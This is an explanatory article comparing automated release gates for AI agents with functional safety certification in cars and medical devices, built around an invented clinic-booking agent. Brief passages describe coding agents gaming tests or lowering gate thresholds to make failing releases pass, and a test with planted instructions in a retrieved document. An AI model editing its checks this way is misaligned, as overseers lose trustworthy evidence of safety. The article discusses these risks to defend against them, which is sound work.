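# Automated release gates for AI agents compared with functional safety certification

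## What are release gates and functional safety certification?

A release gate is an automated check in a software team's build pipeline whose result allows or blocks the release of a new version. Functional safety certification is an older process that makers of cars, medical devices and industrial machinery use to show that safety-critical electronics and software will behave correctly, including when something fails. Both end in a yes-or-no decision about a product, but a gate runs a set of tests in minutes or hours, while certification can take years. For certification, the maker has to supply a hazard analysis, evidence in proportion to the possible harm, a reasoned case that the product is safe enough and, usually, a review by someone who did not build it.

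The comparison now matters in practice because teams put AI agents through release gates. An agent is a language model that uses tools (databases, code, web services) over several steps to finish a task. Unlike a chatbot, which can only produce wrong text, an agent can delete a database table by mistake.

### Continuous integration and the agent release

Release gates grew out of continuous integration, a practice that spread among programmers around 2000. Developers merge small changes into a shared code base, often several times a day, and after each merge a server builds the program and runs its automated tests. A failed test stops the change until somebody fixes it. Most tests of ordinary software have one right answer, and the same input should give the same output every time. When it does not, developers usually treat the test as broken.

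An agent complicates this arrangement in two ways. First, its release contains much more than code. It includes a particular version of the language model, which the team usually rents from another company; a prompt, which gives the model standing instructions with every task; the tools the agent may call; and the permissions for those tools, such as whether it may only read a database or also write to it. A team can change any of these alone, and any change can alter how the whole agent behaves. For example, adding one sentence to the prompt may affect how the agent uses an unchanged tool.

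The other difficulty is that the agent behaves differently from run to run. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Even if developers have the software always take the most probable token, outputs may still differ, because the provider's servers process requests from many customers in batches, and the size of the batch slightly changes how the arithmetic rounds. Small differences add up over a task. If an agent makes twenty choices in a row and takes its usual option 99% of the time at each, independently of the others, about 18% of runs (1 − 0.99^20) will depart from the usual path somewhere. Most departures do no damage, but a single successful test run is weaker evidence about an agent than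 about a conventional program.

### The clinic-booking agent

In this invented example, a company runs an online booking service for clinics, and an operations agent does much of its technical upkeep. The agent moves blocks of appointments when a doctor falls ill, merges duplicate patient records, restarts failed jobs and adds server capacity on busy mornings. It has two powerful tools. One lets it read and change the production database, which holds the real appointments. The other lets it create, resize and delete servers and storage through the cloud provider's interface.

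The agent does 1,000 tasks a day, or 365,000 a year. Before each release, the pipeline runs the new version through 300 test scenarios and blocks it if any finding is labeled "critical" or "high". In live use, the agent does 300 tasks in just over seven hours.

The outcome to avoid is patients missing treatment because their appointment records were lost. Some missed appointments matter little, but a dialysis patient whose session is missing from the calendar may find out only on arriving at the unit, when another patient has the chair. Backups would help, as long as the agent's cloud permissions don't cover them too.

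### Harm, hazard, risk and assurance

Safety engineers have fixed meanings for words that software teams use loosely. The common source is *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards, published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The guide defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity.

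The probability of harm depends on how exposed people are to the hazard, whether an event occurs that can cause harm, and whether the harm can then be avoided or limited. In the clinic example, the hazard is an agent that can delete appointments, and the event is the deletion. Exposure depends on how many patients rely on the records that day. Whether anyone can limit the harm depends on how soon the staff notice and whether they can restore the data before the first patient is due. The label "critical" on a test finding may refer to severity alone or to a mix of severity and likelihood, and readers often cannot tell which.

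Even with exact definitions, somebody has to choose where harm begins. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy for makers of medical devices, observes that harm usually involves a chain of causes, and that every link counts as a harm under the definition. For example, lost records lead to a missed dialysis session, which leads to a hospital admission. Here the harm is the missed treatment and any resulting illness, and the lost records are the event that causes it. A team that treated the lost records as the harm would count a deletion that staff reverse within ten minutes the same as one that nobody notices for a week.

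ISO/IEC's guide defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", so something can be safe and still carry some risk. What counts as tolerable depends on the context and on the current values of society. The guide advises against using "safe" or "safety" as an adjective where it adds no information, because readers tend to take it as a guarantee. For example, it recommends "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

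Electropedia's *functional safety* (2013), an entry in IEC's online dictionary, defines functional safety as the part of safety in this sense that depends on functional and physical units operating correctly in response to their inputs. In *What Is Functional Safety?*, the automation company Omron gives the example of a sensor that cuts the power to an electric motor before it overheats. Heat-resistant insulation protects against the same hazard but isn't functional safety. For the clinics, a filter that blocks any command to delete more than a handful of appointments would count as functional safety, while printing the day's appointment list every morning might be useful but wouldn't count.

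Engineers then sort failures by origin. In an encyclopaedia article for the International Labour Organization, Bell, a former chair of IEC's working group on functional safety, distinguishes random hardware failures, which come from physical faults such as wear and tear, from faults that come from errors in specification and design. Failures of the second kind are called systematic failures. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014) defines one as a failure with a deterministic relation to a certain cause, which only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or the like can eliminate. Replacing a worn part with an identical new one therefore doesn't eliminate it. According to the standard's notes, reproduced in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, engineers can quantify random hardware failures with reasonable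 accuracy but not systematic ones, because they cannot easily predict the events that lead to them.

The agent's failures are systematic under this definition, which depends on what it takes to eliminate the cause. The cause lies in the model's training, the prompt, the tools or the permissions, not in a worn-out part, and it remains until somebody changes one of them. The failures still fit the scheme awkwardly, because chance affects when they appear and so they look random. The same task may go well 49 times and badly on the fiftieth.

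Assurance means justified confidence in a claim. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2019), a vocabulary standard that ISO and IEC share with the engineers' association IEEE, bases assurance on stated claims supported by argument and evidence. Last December it was replaced by a new edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), which leaves out the vocabulary for assuring a service in continuous operation, such as a booking service. The distinction between claim and evidence is still useful to the company. If it claims that the agent will not cause patients to miss treatment, it can cite as evidence that version 41 produced no critical finding in 300 scenarios, but somebody still has to argue that this evidence supports the claim.

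### The general standards

Five standards recur throughout the comparison, and committees are revising three of them.

IEC 61508 is the general functional safety standard for electrical, electronic and programmable systems that carry out safety functions in any industry. It is mainly meant to help committees write standards for their own sectors, but it also applies directly where a sector has none. The second edition, from 2010, is still in force. Voting on Part 1 of the third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on November 13, 2026, but IEC had not published it by early December. On its *Standards Development* page, The 61508 Association, a British industry group, expects the new edition in early 2027. It will set more detailed requirements for people's competence, add rules on how independent the assessors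 must be, and clarify how artificial intelligence fits into the scope.

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles (ISO, 2018). It covers hazards from malfunctioning electronic systems. The draft of Part 8 of the next edition, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2026), went to a twelve-week ballot on October 14, 2026, so the 2018 edition will remain in force for some time. The draft still excludes the nominal performance of the electronics, meaning how well they do their job when nothing is broken.

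ISO 21448 covers much of that gap. A camera may work as its designers intended and still miss a pedestrian against a low sun. The standard's first and current edition, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), addresses such hazards, which arise from an incomplete specification or a component that does not perform well enough. According to the Swedish standards institute's listing, SIS's *Vägfordon* (2022), the standard also covers foreseeable misuse but excludes cybersecurity threats and the faults covered by ISO 26262. An AI agent that misreads an instruction and deletes the wrong appointments is much more like the camera missing a pedestrian than like a short circuit.

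ISO 14971 governs risk management for medical devices. Manufacturers must identify hazards, estimate and evaluate the risks, control them, and keep monitoring after the device is on sale. The current edition dates from 2019, and its definitions of harm and risk match those in the ISO/IEC guide.

IEC 62304, *Medical device software* (2006), covers the software's life cycle, from planning and requirements through design and testing to maintenance and the handling of reported problems. According to its abstract, it does not cover validation or final release of the device, even when the device consists entirely of software. A team that follows the standard must therefore show by other means that its product is fit to release.

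The current version of IEC 62304 is the 2006 text as amended in 2015. IEC withdrew one draft of a second edition around the start of 2022, and a new committee draft in 2025 received nearly 1,500 comments. In July 2026, the Johner Institute expected another committee draft within weeks, a final draft no earlier than 2028, and possibly publication in 2029. IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026), a vendor's guide last updated in late October, also describes the second edition as a draft.

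The present text covers only medical device software, but the draft scope in *Medical device software*, from the British standards body BSI, extends to "health software". That category includes products for the delivery of care, and the draft lists hospital information systems and electronic health records among its examples. A clinic-booking service could plausibly qualify, although the examples do not include one.

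### What "certification" covers

People use "certification" for at least five procedures, which differ in who makes the judgement and what the judgement is about.

In industrial safety, certification usually means an assessment by a certifier. For example, the maker of a safety controller pays an outside organisation to examine the design and development process against IEC 61508, and receives a certificate that names the product and the level of rigour it reached. The consultancy Gofore (2025) mentions the TÜVs, the German inspection companies, as typical assessors. The assessment is a commercial arrangement that customers often insist on, and the certificate does not give government permission to sell the product.

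Under the European Union's type approval system, a designated technical service tests examples of a vehicle model, and a national authority must approve the model before the manufacturer may sell it. The manufacturer then issues a certificate of conformity with every vehicle it builds to the approved type. The United States does not require approval before sale, and manufacturers instead certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards. Once the vehicles are on sale, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration buys some to test, investigates defects and can order recalls.

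American medical devices face a regulator earlier. Most moderate-risk devices need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for which the maker must show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. The riskiest devices need approval, for which the maker must show reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. Many low-risk devices need neither. The FDA recognises the amended first edition of IEC 62304, as IntuitionLabs notes, so a manufacturer can cite conformity with it to support an application, but the FDA still decides on the device.

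In the EU, the corresponding judgement comes from a notified body, which is an organisation, often a private company, designated by a member state for this purpose. It audits the manufacturer's quality system, reviews the technical documentation and issues a certificate. On that basis, the manufacturer declares conformity and applies the CE mark. For most devices in the lowest risk class, manufacturers declare conformity without a notified body. If the EU's Official Journal lists a standard as harmonised, a device that conforms to it is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. According to the Johner Institute, the amended IEC 62304 is not harmonised under the current medical device regulation, although the institute considers it the state of the art.

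None of these procedures would currently apply to the clinic-booking agent. American law excludes software for the administrative support of a health care facility, explicitly including appointment schedules, from its definition of a medical device. European law counts software as a medical device only if the manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, which ordinary booking software does not have. Under these device laws, the company may release a new version of the agent without showing anything to a regulator or a notified body, and the 300-scenario test is its own requirement.

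## How does an automated gate decide whether an agent may ship?

With no regulator involved, the clinic-booking agent ships whenever its pipeline reports success. The pipeline has several stages, and an early choice, such as the wording of a check, can affect the result as much as the final rule.

Most public descriptions of such pipelines come from companies that sell or promote testing tools and cloud services. Their documentation is good evidence of how teams build gates, but it doesn't measure how many harmful releases a gate has stopped.

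### One run from start to finish

Suppose a developer adds a sentence to the booking agent's prompt telling it to clear up duplicate appointments faster. The developer submits the edit as a pull request, a proposal to merge it into the shared code, and the pipeline starts because the prompt is on its list of watched files. Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI*, a guide to gating the coding agent Claude Code, gives an example pipeline that watches a list of files and also runs the whole suite every night. The nightly run is useful to a team that uses an outside provider's model, since the provider may change the model while the team's files stay the same.

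Next, the pipeline builds the candidate, which is the exact combination of model, prompt, tools and permissions that would go live, and puts it in a sandbox. For the booking agent, the sandbox would hold a copy of the database filled with invented patients and a stand-in for the cloud provider's interface. Anthropic's script also deletes the tests from the agent's copy of the code and grades with a set saved before the first run, because an agent that found the tests could pass them without doing the task properly.

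The gate then runs the candidate through the scenario suite. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 real tasks from recent work and adding a test after every production incident. The example in Microsoft's *Build regression testing pipelines to detect agent drift* begins with a five-minute set of tests. If the candidate passes, the full 45-minute set runs in parallel with probes for bugs the team has already fixed, such as a miscalculated refund.

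Some tools generate the scenarios. *Generating Evals with WIQD* (Levert, 2026) describes one that reads an agent's manifest, the file that declares its instructions, data sources and actions, and proposes tests for each. For an assistant that answers questions about personnel policy, the proposed tests covered what the manifest declared. Levert still had to add cases where something goes wrong around the agent, such as a user saying no at the confirmation step or a retrieved document containing planted instructions. Levert considers generated tests that nobody has read worse than no tests, because people stop looking when they see the green check mark.

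An agent may behave differently each time, so a careful team runs every scenario more than once. The Instructor PHP library lets the team repeat a case in fresh sessions and require a certain fraction of the runs to pass. The Strands Agents toolkit requires a new copy of the agent for each case, so that its memory of one case can't affect the next. A required fraction suits quality checks better than safety checks, because if four passes out of five are enough, the booking agent can delete the wrong appointments in the fifth run and still pass the scenario.

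Each run leaves a trace, a record of what the agent wrote, which tools it called and what they returned. The pipeline can grade the trace by fixed rules written in ordinary code. For the booking agent, one rule could count the appointments before and after a task and fail the run if any had disappeared. Alternatively, a second language model, called a model grader, can score the trace against written criteria, such as whether the agent told the clinic truthfully what it had done.

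In *Building Deployment Gates for LLMs and AI Agents in Financial Services*, De Jesus (2026) used both a model grader and a fixed rule in a project that grew out of work with a large bank. On a ten-question sample from a set of questions about company filings, the model grader checked whether the source documents supported Claude Haiku's answers and gave it 97%. The fixed rule compared its numbers with the correct ones, allowing a 5% difference, and gave it only 60%. Claude Haiku's answers were faithful to the documents, but the numbers in them were often wrong.

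Fixed rules catch only the problems somebody anticipated. In Anthropic's invented example, a developer at an insurer shortens a coding agent's instructions and drops a line that forbids logging whole responses. The agent then adds logging to a claim-status page that records the whole response, including a free-text field with a customer's name and phone number. A script that checks for fields tagged as personal data misses the problem because nobody tagged that field. The merge fails only because another script checks for whole responses in the log.

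A severity gate needs a severity label for each finding, or failed check. Often somebody assigns the label to the check in advance, for example by deciding that a missing approval rule is critical, and every failure of that check gets the same label. A cruder method, used in a sample script in Promptfoo's *CI/CD Integration for LLM Evaluation and Security*, treats a failure as critical if the error message contains the word "security" or "injection". If the booking agent wiped a day's calendar and the message read "expected 214 appointments, found 0", that script would not count the failure as critical.

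The pipeline then combines the findings into one result, and the team has to decide how to count tests that crashed. Promptfoo counts errors separately from failures, and its sample formula for the pass rate leaves them out, dividing successes by successes plus failures. Suppose 60 of the booking agent's 300 scenarios end in errors and 235 of the other 240 pass. The formula gives 97.9%, above the sample threshold of 95%, even though a fifth of the scenarios neither passed nor failed.

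The result reaches the rest of the pipeline as an exit code, a number that every program returns when it ends. Zero means success and anything else means failure. Strands Agents returns 1 for failed tests, 2 for bad input and 3 for an unexpected error. A failure blocks a merge only if the team has made passing the check a condition for merging.

Finally, the pipeline writes a report, typically as a comment on the pull request with links to the traces. Because risk officers don't read traces, De Jesus also built them a web page that shows the latest pass or fail for each model and agent. The project called the process "certification" internally, but De Jesus stresses that it issues no certificate and that people still make the approval decision.

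In outline, a severity gate works like this:

```
on a change to model, prompt, tools, permissions or suite, and every night:
    candidate = build(change)
    findings = []
    for scenario in suite:                    # 300 for the booking agent
        repeat k times:
            trace = run(candidate, scenario, fresh sandbox)
            for check in scenario.checks:     # fixed rule or model grader
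                if check fails on trace:
                    add (check, severity of check, trace) to findings
    open = findings not in the baseline and not waived
    write report(findings, open)
    if any finding in open is "high" or "critical":
        exit 1                                # block
    exit 0                                    # ship
```

### Four decision rules

A different rule can replace the one in the last lines of the outline. Four rules are common, and they lead to different decisions in ordinary cases. The table below uses invented results, in which the booking agent's current production version passed 294 of its 300 scenarios.

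| Candidate version | Block on "high" or "critical" | Block below a 95% pass rate | Block if worse than production | Check declared tools and permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 pass; the one failure deletes a day's appointments ("critical") | Block | Ship | Ship | Ship |
| 280 pass; 20 clumsy messages ("low") | Ship | Block | Block | Ship |
| 288 pass; 12 clumsy messages ("low") | Ship | Ship | Block | Ship |
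| 300 pass; new permission to delete backups, with no approval rule | Ship | Ship | Ship | Block |

The severity rule is the only one of the four based on how serious a test failure is, so its result depends entirely on the severity labels. It also sets no limit on the number of low-severity findings, so an agent with twenty can ship as easily as an agent with one, even if the twenty together show that it has become much worse at its job.

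A pass-rate rule counts every failure equally. In the bank project, Claude Sonnet failed because it scored 81.3% on 150 questions against a threshold of 85%. It answered 122 questions correctly, and any 128 would have been enough. Some tools average scores instead of counting passes. In Google's Agents CLI, a command-line tool, the threshold is the lowest acceptable mean score. *Use your eval as a CI gate with Agents CLI* (eliasecchig, 2026) gives an example with a threshold of 4 out of 5. With 300 scenarios, one disastrous run that scores 1 while all the others score 5 lowers the mean by about 0.013.

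A regression rule compares the candidate with an earlier version. Microsoft calls the reference results a "gold baseline" and says they typically come from the current production version. This rule suits tasks with no known acceptable score, but it lets through any fault the earlier version already had. If the rule allows a loss of one percentage point per release and each release becomes the next reference, the agent can lose ten points in ten releases without ever being blocked. A rule that allows no loss will block harmless changes because of random variation, which is why the report from Microsoft's evaluation tool for GitHub includes confidence intervals and a statistical comparison between versions.

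The meaning of a regression score depends on what the tool compares. Docker warns that its own tests measure similarity to a saved conversation, not correctness. Microsoft notes in a November 2026 guide that a new grader prompt or threshold shifts the scores even when the agent's behavior is unchanged.

The remaining rule checks the files that declare an agent's tools, permissions and approval rules for gaps, without running the agent. Three Moons Lab's open-source tool *Agents Shipgate* works this way. In its demonstration, it scans a customer-support agent that can issue refunds and produces two critical findings, 14 high and two medium. Both critical findings concern the refund tool, because the files contain no approval rule for it and no evidence that a repeated request won't pay the customer twice. The critical findings make the decision "blocked", and the other 16 go to a human for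 review.

Such a scan takes seconds and gives the same result every time. For the booking agent, it could reveal that the cloud tool can delete storage without approval, even if no scenario leads the agent to do so. The scan can't measure how likely the agent is to use the permission, or show whether the running system enforces an approval rule declared in the files. Three Moons Lab also provides a verdict that a plain pass-or-fail gate lacks, "insufficient evidence", for cases in which the files are too vague to judge.

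Teams can combine the rules. De Jesus's gate for an agent that analyzes company filings requires at least 85% accuracy, 80% support from the documents and 90% correct tool use. It also requires 100% compliance, so a single prohibited phrase such as "guaranteed returns" fails the whole run. This compliance requirement works like a severity rule with one severe category. The equivalent for the booking agent would be to block the release if any run loses an appointment, whatever the average.

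### Baselines and waivers

A team that turns on a severity gate for an existing agent often finds that nothing can ship. According to Three Moons Lab's *AI agent CI/CD*, the first scan usually finds a dozen problems, the team can't fix them within its current work cycle, and the gate stays "advisory forever", reporting findings that nobody has to act on. In Three Moons Lab's own demonstration, the advisory report reads "blocked", but the exit code is zero, so the merge can go ahead.

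The company's remedy is a baseline, a file listing the findings the team has accepted for now. The gate then blocks only on critical or high findings that are not in the file. It identifies old findings by a fingerprint made from the check, the tool's name and the form of the evidence, so a cosmetic edit doesn't make an old finding count as new, but a change to the tool does.

For a finding that the team considers mistaken, Three Moons Lab recommends a suppression, an entry in the settings file that turns off one check for one tool. Its example suppresses a finding about a missing description for a search tool that the team is about to delete. The team must give a written reason for a suppression, but not for a baseline entry, which lets it ship with a real weakness that the check has found. Three Moons Lab does advise teams to add to the baseline rarely and only with approval from a code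 owner, a person designated to approve changes to particular files. In its newer documentation, accepted findings also go to human review instead of passing silently.

A baseline entry is in effect a waiver, a recorded decision to release despite a finding that would otherwise block the release. The reason for a waiver may stop applying while the waiver remains in force. Suppose the booking company accepts the finding that its agent can delete storage without approval, because the prompt tells the agent to ask first. Four versions later, the company has rewritten the prompt and switched models. The tool and its permissions are the same, so the fingerprint still matches and the finding remains accepted. An expiry date would force someone to review the finding, but the sample suppression contains only the check, the tool and the reason.

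### Who can change the threshold

The threshold is usually a line in a file that the developers maintain. Three Moons Lab lets a team edit the settings to change the severity of any check and which severities block a release. Strands Agents has an option that makes the program return zero whatever the tests find, so that a team can record results without stopping the build. Anyone allowed to edit these files can make a failing release pass, unless the repository requires someone else's approval. In Anthropic's guide, the team that owns a configuration change also approves it.

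Coding agents can now make such edits too. Google's instructions for coding agents list lowering the threshold among the shortcuts to avoid, because it "hides real failures". Three Moons Lab tells coding agents never to approve their own changes or weaken the gate to make it pass, and its tool sends weakened pipeline settings to a human reviewer. This review works even if a coding agent ignores its instructions, as long as the agent can't approve the merge.

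*AGENTOPS03-BP02 Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment (AgentOps)*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), advises teams to base initial thresholds on the agent's current baseline and tighten them as it builds up a record. This keeps the gate from blocking everything on its first day, but the initial threshold then reflects what the agent already achieves, which may not be good enough for dialysis patients.

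### Thirty-eight runs of a marketing agent

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) gives a fuller account of one gate in use. The gate tested a marketing-analytics assistant made up of eight specialized agents built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The assistant had no outside users yet. Maiorano ran the gate 38 times over four weeks and more than 20 internal releases, while the main suite grew from 59 to 133 scenarios. A few diagnostic runs used smaller suites, the smallest with 13 scenarios. The scenarios covered ordinary requests, long tasks with several tools, questions likely to prompt made-up answers, and attacks.

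Every release had to meet five thresholds:

| Dimension | What it measures | Threshold | Range over 38 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | Tests completed without a flagged problem | At least 80% | 91.5–100% |
| Context preservation | Research conversations in which the assistant kept track of earlier turns | At least 90% | 100% |
| Latency | Time within which 95% of responses arrived | Under 15 seconds | 8.0–14.6 seconds |
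| Safety | Attack and boundary tests passed | At least 95% | 96–100% |
| Evidence coverage | Answers needing outside information that cited a source | At least 80% | 50–100% |

The gate promoted a release to the next stage if it met all five thresholds and rolled it back if any score fell below 70% of its threshold. It held any other release until an engineer had reviewed it. Of 38 runs, the gate rolled back the first two and promoted the other 36. In both rolled-back runs, only half of the relevant answers cited a source, below the rollback cut-off of 56%.

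Maiorano then recalculated the decisions with parts of the gate removed. Without evidence coverage, all 38 runs would have passed, including the two that the full gate had rolled back. Without the safety check, no decision would have changed, since safety had never fallen below its threshold. Maiorano concludes that missing citations were the best sign of a severe regression. But the calculation counts a build as severely bad because the full gate rolled it back, so by definition the full gate can't miss one. The calculation shows which threshold produced the two rollbacks. Testing whether the gate separated harmful releases from harmless ones would require a record of harm collected independently of the gate.

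The gate is a program and can contain mistakes. Maiorano's pseudocode treats higher scores as better for every metric, including latency. As printed, it would have promoted none of the 38 runs, because all of them had latencies below 15 seconds, so the gate in use must have worked differently. The pseudocode also gives a safety score of 100% to any test suite without safety tests.

To check the grading, Maiorano took 60 individual test cases, 20 that the system had failed and 40 that it had passed, and showed them without the verdicts to two people and a model grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model grader agreed with the gate on 38 of the 60, or 63.3%. Some of that agreement would arise by chance. The gate had accepted 40 cases and the grader accepted 44, so two judges accepting at those rates independently would agree on about 57.8%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement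 over chance the judges achieved:

κ = (0.633 − 0.578) / (1 − 0.578) ≈ 0.13

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two people's agreement with the gate was at or slightly above chance, with kappas of 0.17 and 0.00.

Maiorano explains the low figure by saying the gate and the model grader check different things. Of the 20 cases the gate rejected, 16 were too slow and four had errors in routing between agents or extracting measurements. None of these problems is visible in the response text, and the grader accepted 13 of the 20 cases, which accounts for 13 of the 22 disagreements. In the other nine, the gate passed a response that the grader rejected for its content, for example because it broke off midway or named a product feature that doesn't exist. Maiorano reasonably counts these as useful additional coverage, but some are the kind of failure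 the gate's task-success score was supposed to detect.

The model grader may still have been wrong. Its kappa was 0.44 with one person and 0.15 with the other, and the two people reached only 0.36 with each other. Both of Maiorano's model-human scores would have blocked a release under the sample settings of evalgate, another open-source tool, which require a kappa of at least 0.7 between the model grader and human judgments.

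The safety scores changed only when the suite changed, an odd pattern that Maiorano does not discuss. For example, all nine runs with 59 scenarios scored 97%, and all eight runs with 106 scenarios scored 96%. The simplest explanation is that the same few safety tests failed in release after release, though the scores alone can't confirm it. Of the 36 promoted runs, 34 had a safety score below 100%.

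Maiorano describes the 95% threshold as near-zero tolerance, with a 5% allowance for borderline cases, but the rule doesn't restrict the allowance to those cases. The safety scenarios range from constraints on tone to an attempt to extract the access key to the customer database, and a failure of either kind lowers the score by the same amount. For health care, Maiorano suggests a threshold of at least 99%. If 100 of the booking agent's 300 scenarios were safety tests, a 99% threshold would still allow one failure, which could be a rude message to a receptionist or the deletion of every appointment at a dialysis unit.

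## What does a severity rating decide in a car or a medical device?

A severity gate would treat the rude message and the deleted appointments differently if someone had labeled them correctly. The label describes a defect that a test has already found, and it determines whether the release stops. Makers of cars and medical devices instead rate the severity of hazards, and they do so before designing the product. The rating determines how much work they must do, for example how thoroughly they must test the parts that could cause the harm.

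This matters most when the tests find no failures. If the booking agent passes all 300 scenarios, its gate has no label to act on, and the team can ship without further work. A brake system that passes all its tests could still kill people if it failed later, so its rating doesn't change and the maker must still do the work it requires.

### Severity, exposure and controllability in cars

Part 3 of ISO 26262 places the rating in the concept phase. Engineers first define the system under analysis, such as the brakes. They then rate its hazards before writing the functional safety concept, which contains the first safety requirements. After identifying the hazards in a separate step, they combine each one with a driving situation to form a "hazardous event". The consultancy Kugler Maag gives the example of headlights that go out on a winding country road at night.

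Engineers rate each hazardous event on three scales. The top and bottom classes appear in Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*, and the full scales run as follows:

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light to moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simple to control |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
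| 3 | Life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Medium probability | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
| 4 | – | High probability | – |

*STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes how engineers can estimate the severity of a collision from crash statistics and the change in the car's speed on impact. Exposure measures how often the driving situation arises, not how often the part fails. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), engineers can take many exposure values from standard tables, such as those of the German car industry association. Engineers rate controllability by assuming an average driver in suitable condition. As a guide, C1 means that at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, C2 at least 90%, and C3 fewer than 90%.

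A zero on any scale takes the event out of the standard's safety process. For all other combinations, Jama Software's *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?* reproduces the standard's grid, which gives the same results as adding up the three class numbers:

| S + E + C | Result |
|---|---|
| 6 or less | QM (ordinary quality management) |
| 7 | ASIL A |
| 8 | ASIL B |
| 9 | ASIL C |
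| 10 | ASIL D |

Suppose a driver in town traffic presses the brake pedal at 50 km/h and nothing happens. A car at that speed can kill a pedestrian, so the severity is S3. Drivers brake in town on almost every trip, so the exposure is E4. Some drivers would steer clear or stop with the parking brake, but probably fewer than 90%, so the controllability is C3. The three numbers add up to 10, which gives ASIL D.

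Now suppose only the antilock function fails, on an icy road. The crash could be just as bad (S3), but most drivers meet ice only a few times a year (E2), and most of them could still slow down and steer (C2). The sum is 7, which gives ASIL A. A label based on severity alone would be the same for both failures.

The scales can be interpreted in more than one way. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) points out that exposure can mean either how often a situation occurs or what share of the operating time it takes up. Braking occurs on almost every trip (E4), but if it takes up only 5% of driving time, the standard's duration examples give E3, and the rating for brake failure drops from ASIL D to ASIL C. Frequency makes more sense here, because a brake that has already failed causes harm the next time the driver needs it.

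For each event with an ASIL, engineers write a safety goal, such as "the car slows down when the driver presses the pedal". The goal inherits the event's ASIL, which then applies to the design. In *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System* (2018), Becker, Arthur and Brewer worked through the concept phase for brakes with antilock, traction and stability control, and derived eight safety goals and 198 functional safety requirements.

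### What a higher ASIL adds

*Agonising Over ASILS* (2018), a paper on electric motors built into wheels, quotes the standard's definition of an ASIL as the requirements and safety measures "to apply for avoiding an unreasonable residual risk". An ASIL is therefore a set of obligations and doesn't measure how safe the finished product is.

With a QM rating, the maker's normal quality management is enough. The standard recommends stricter methods as the rating rises from A to D. For software design, it recommends diagrams with defined symbols and rules more strongly for C and D than for A and B. For testing, it strongly recommends that tests run every statement in the code for ASIL A, and that they also cover both outcomes of every decision from B upwards. For D, the tests should also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For example, if software releases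 a brake only when the pedal is up and the car is moving, one pair of tests must vary only the pedal and another only the movement.

Review also becomes stricter as the level rises. The standard doesn't require a functional safety assessment for ASIL A. For ASIL D, it requires one by an assessor who is independent of the responsible department in management, resources and release authority. The higher levels also have numerical targets for random hardware failures.

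### Severity and probability in medical devices

ISO 14971 has no universal grid. Each manufacturer defines its own levels of severity and probability and decides which combinations it will accept. To estimate a risk, the manufacturer assigns a value to the severity of the harm and another to its probability. It can split the probability in two:

P = P₁ × P₂

P₁ is the probability that a hazardous situation occurs, meaning that people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard. P₂ is the probability that this situation leads to harm. For the clinics, the hazardous situation could be that a dialysis patient's session is missing from the calendar when it is due. P₁ depends on the agent, the backups and the staff. P₂ depends on the patient's health and on whether the unit can still find a free chair.

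Software makes P₁ hard to estimate. In its 2015 amendment to IEC 62304, IEC notes that no consensus exists on how to estimate the probability of a software failure. It therefore advises manufacturers to set that probability to 1 and estimate only the other events in the chain. Suppose the agent deletes a dialysis session, the staff fail to restore it in time in 5% of such cases, and one in five of the patients affected falls ill:

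P = 1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01

The result means that one deletion in a hundred would make a patient ill. It doesn't measure how often the agent deletes sessions. If the manufacturer can't estimate the other events either, it judges the risk by the severity of the harm alone. In this one case, the manufacturer's method resembles a severity gate, but that judgment still sets how much work the manufacturer must do.

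The Johner Institute complains that manufacturers misread the rule because they overlook its explanation. The assumption helps them choose a safety class for the software and doesn't mean they should expect it to fail every time.

### Classes A, B and C

IEC 62304 has three software safety classes. Since the 2015 amendment, manufacturers have chosen the class based on the risk that remains after controls outside the software, which can be hardware, an independent software system or health care procedures. Software belongs in class A if it can't contribute to a hazardous situation, or if the remaining risk is acceptable. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the software belongs in class B when the possible harm is a non-serious injury and in class C when it is death or serious injury. The manufacturer may then add outside controls and classify the software again.

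| Class | Main work required |
|---|---|
| A | Development plan; requirements; system tests; record of known defects; control of versions and changes; maintenance; handling of reported problems |
| B | All of the above, plus a software architecture; verification of individual units; integration tests; analysis and control of the ways the software could contribute to a hazardous situation |
| C | All of the above, plus planned standards, methods and tools; separation of software parts where safety depends on it; detailed design of every unit and interface; extra acceptance criteria for units |

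Even in class A, the manufacturer must check that it has tested or otherwise verified every software requirement, and must record who ran the tests. The booking agent's pipeline could easily keep such records. But a scenario suite built from recent tasks and past incidents may miss some requirements, and the team wouldn't know unless it had written down the requirements and matched them to scenarios.

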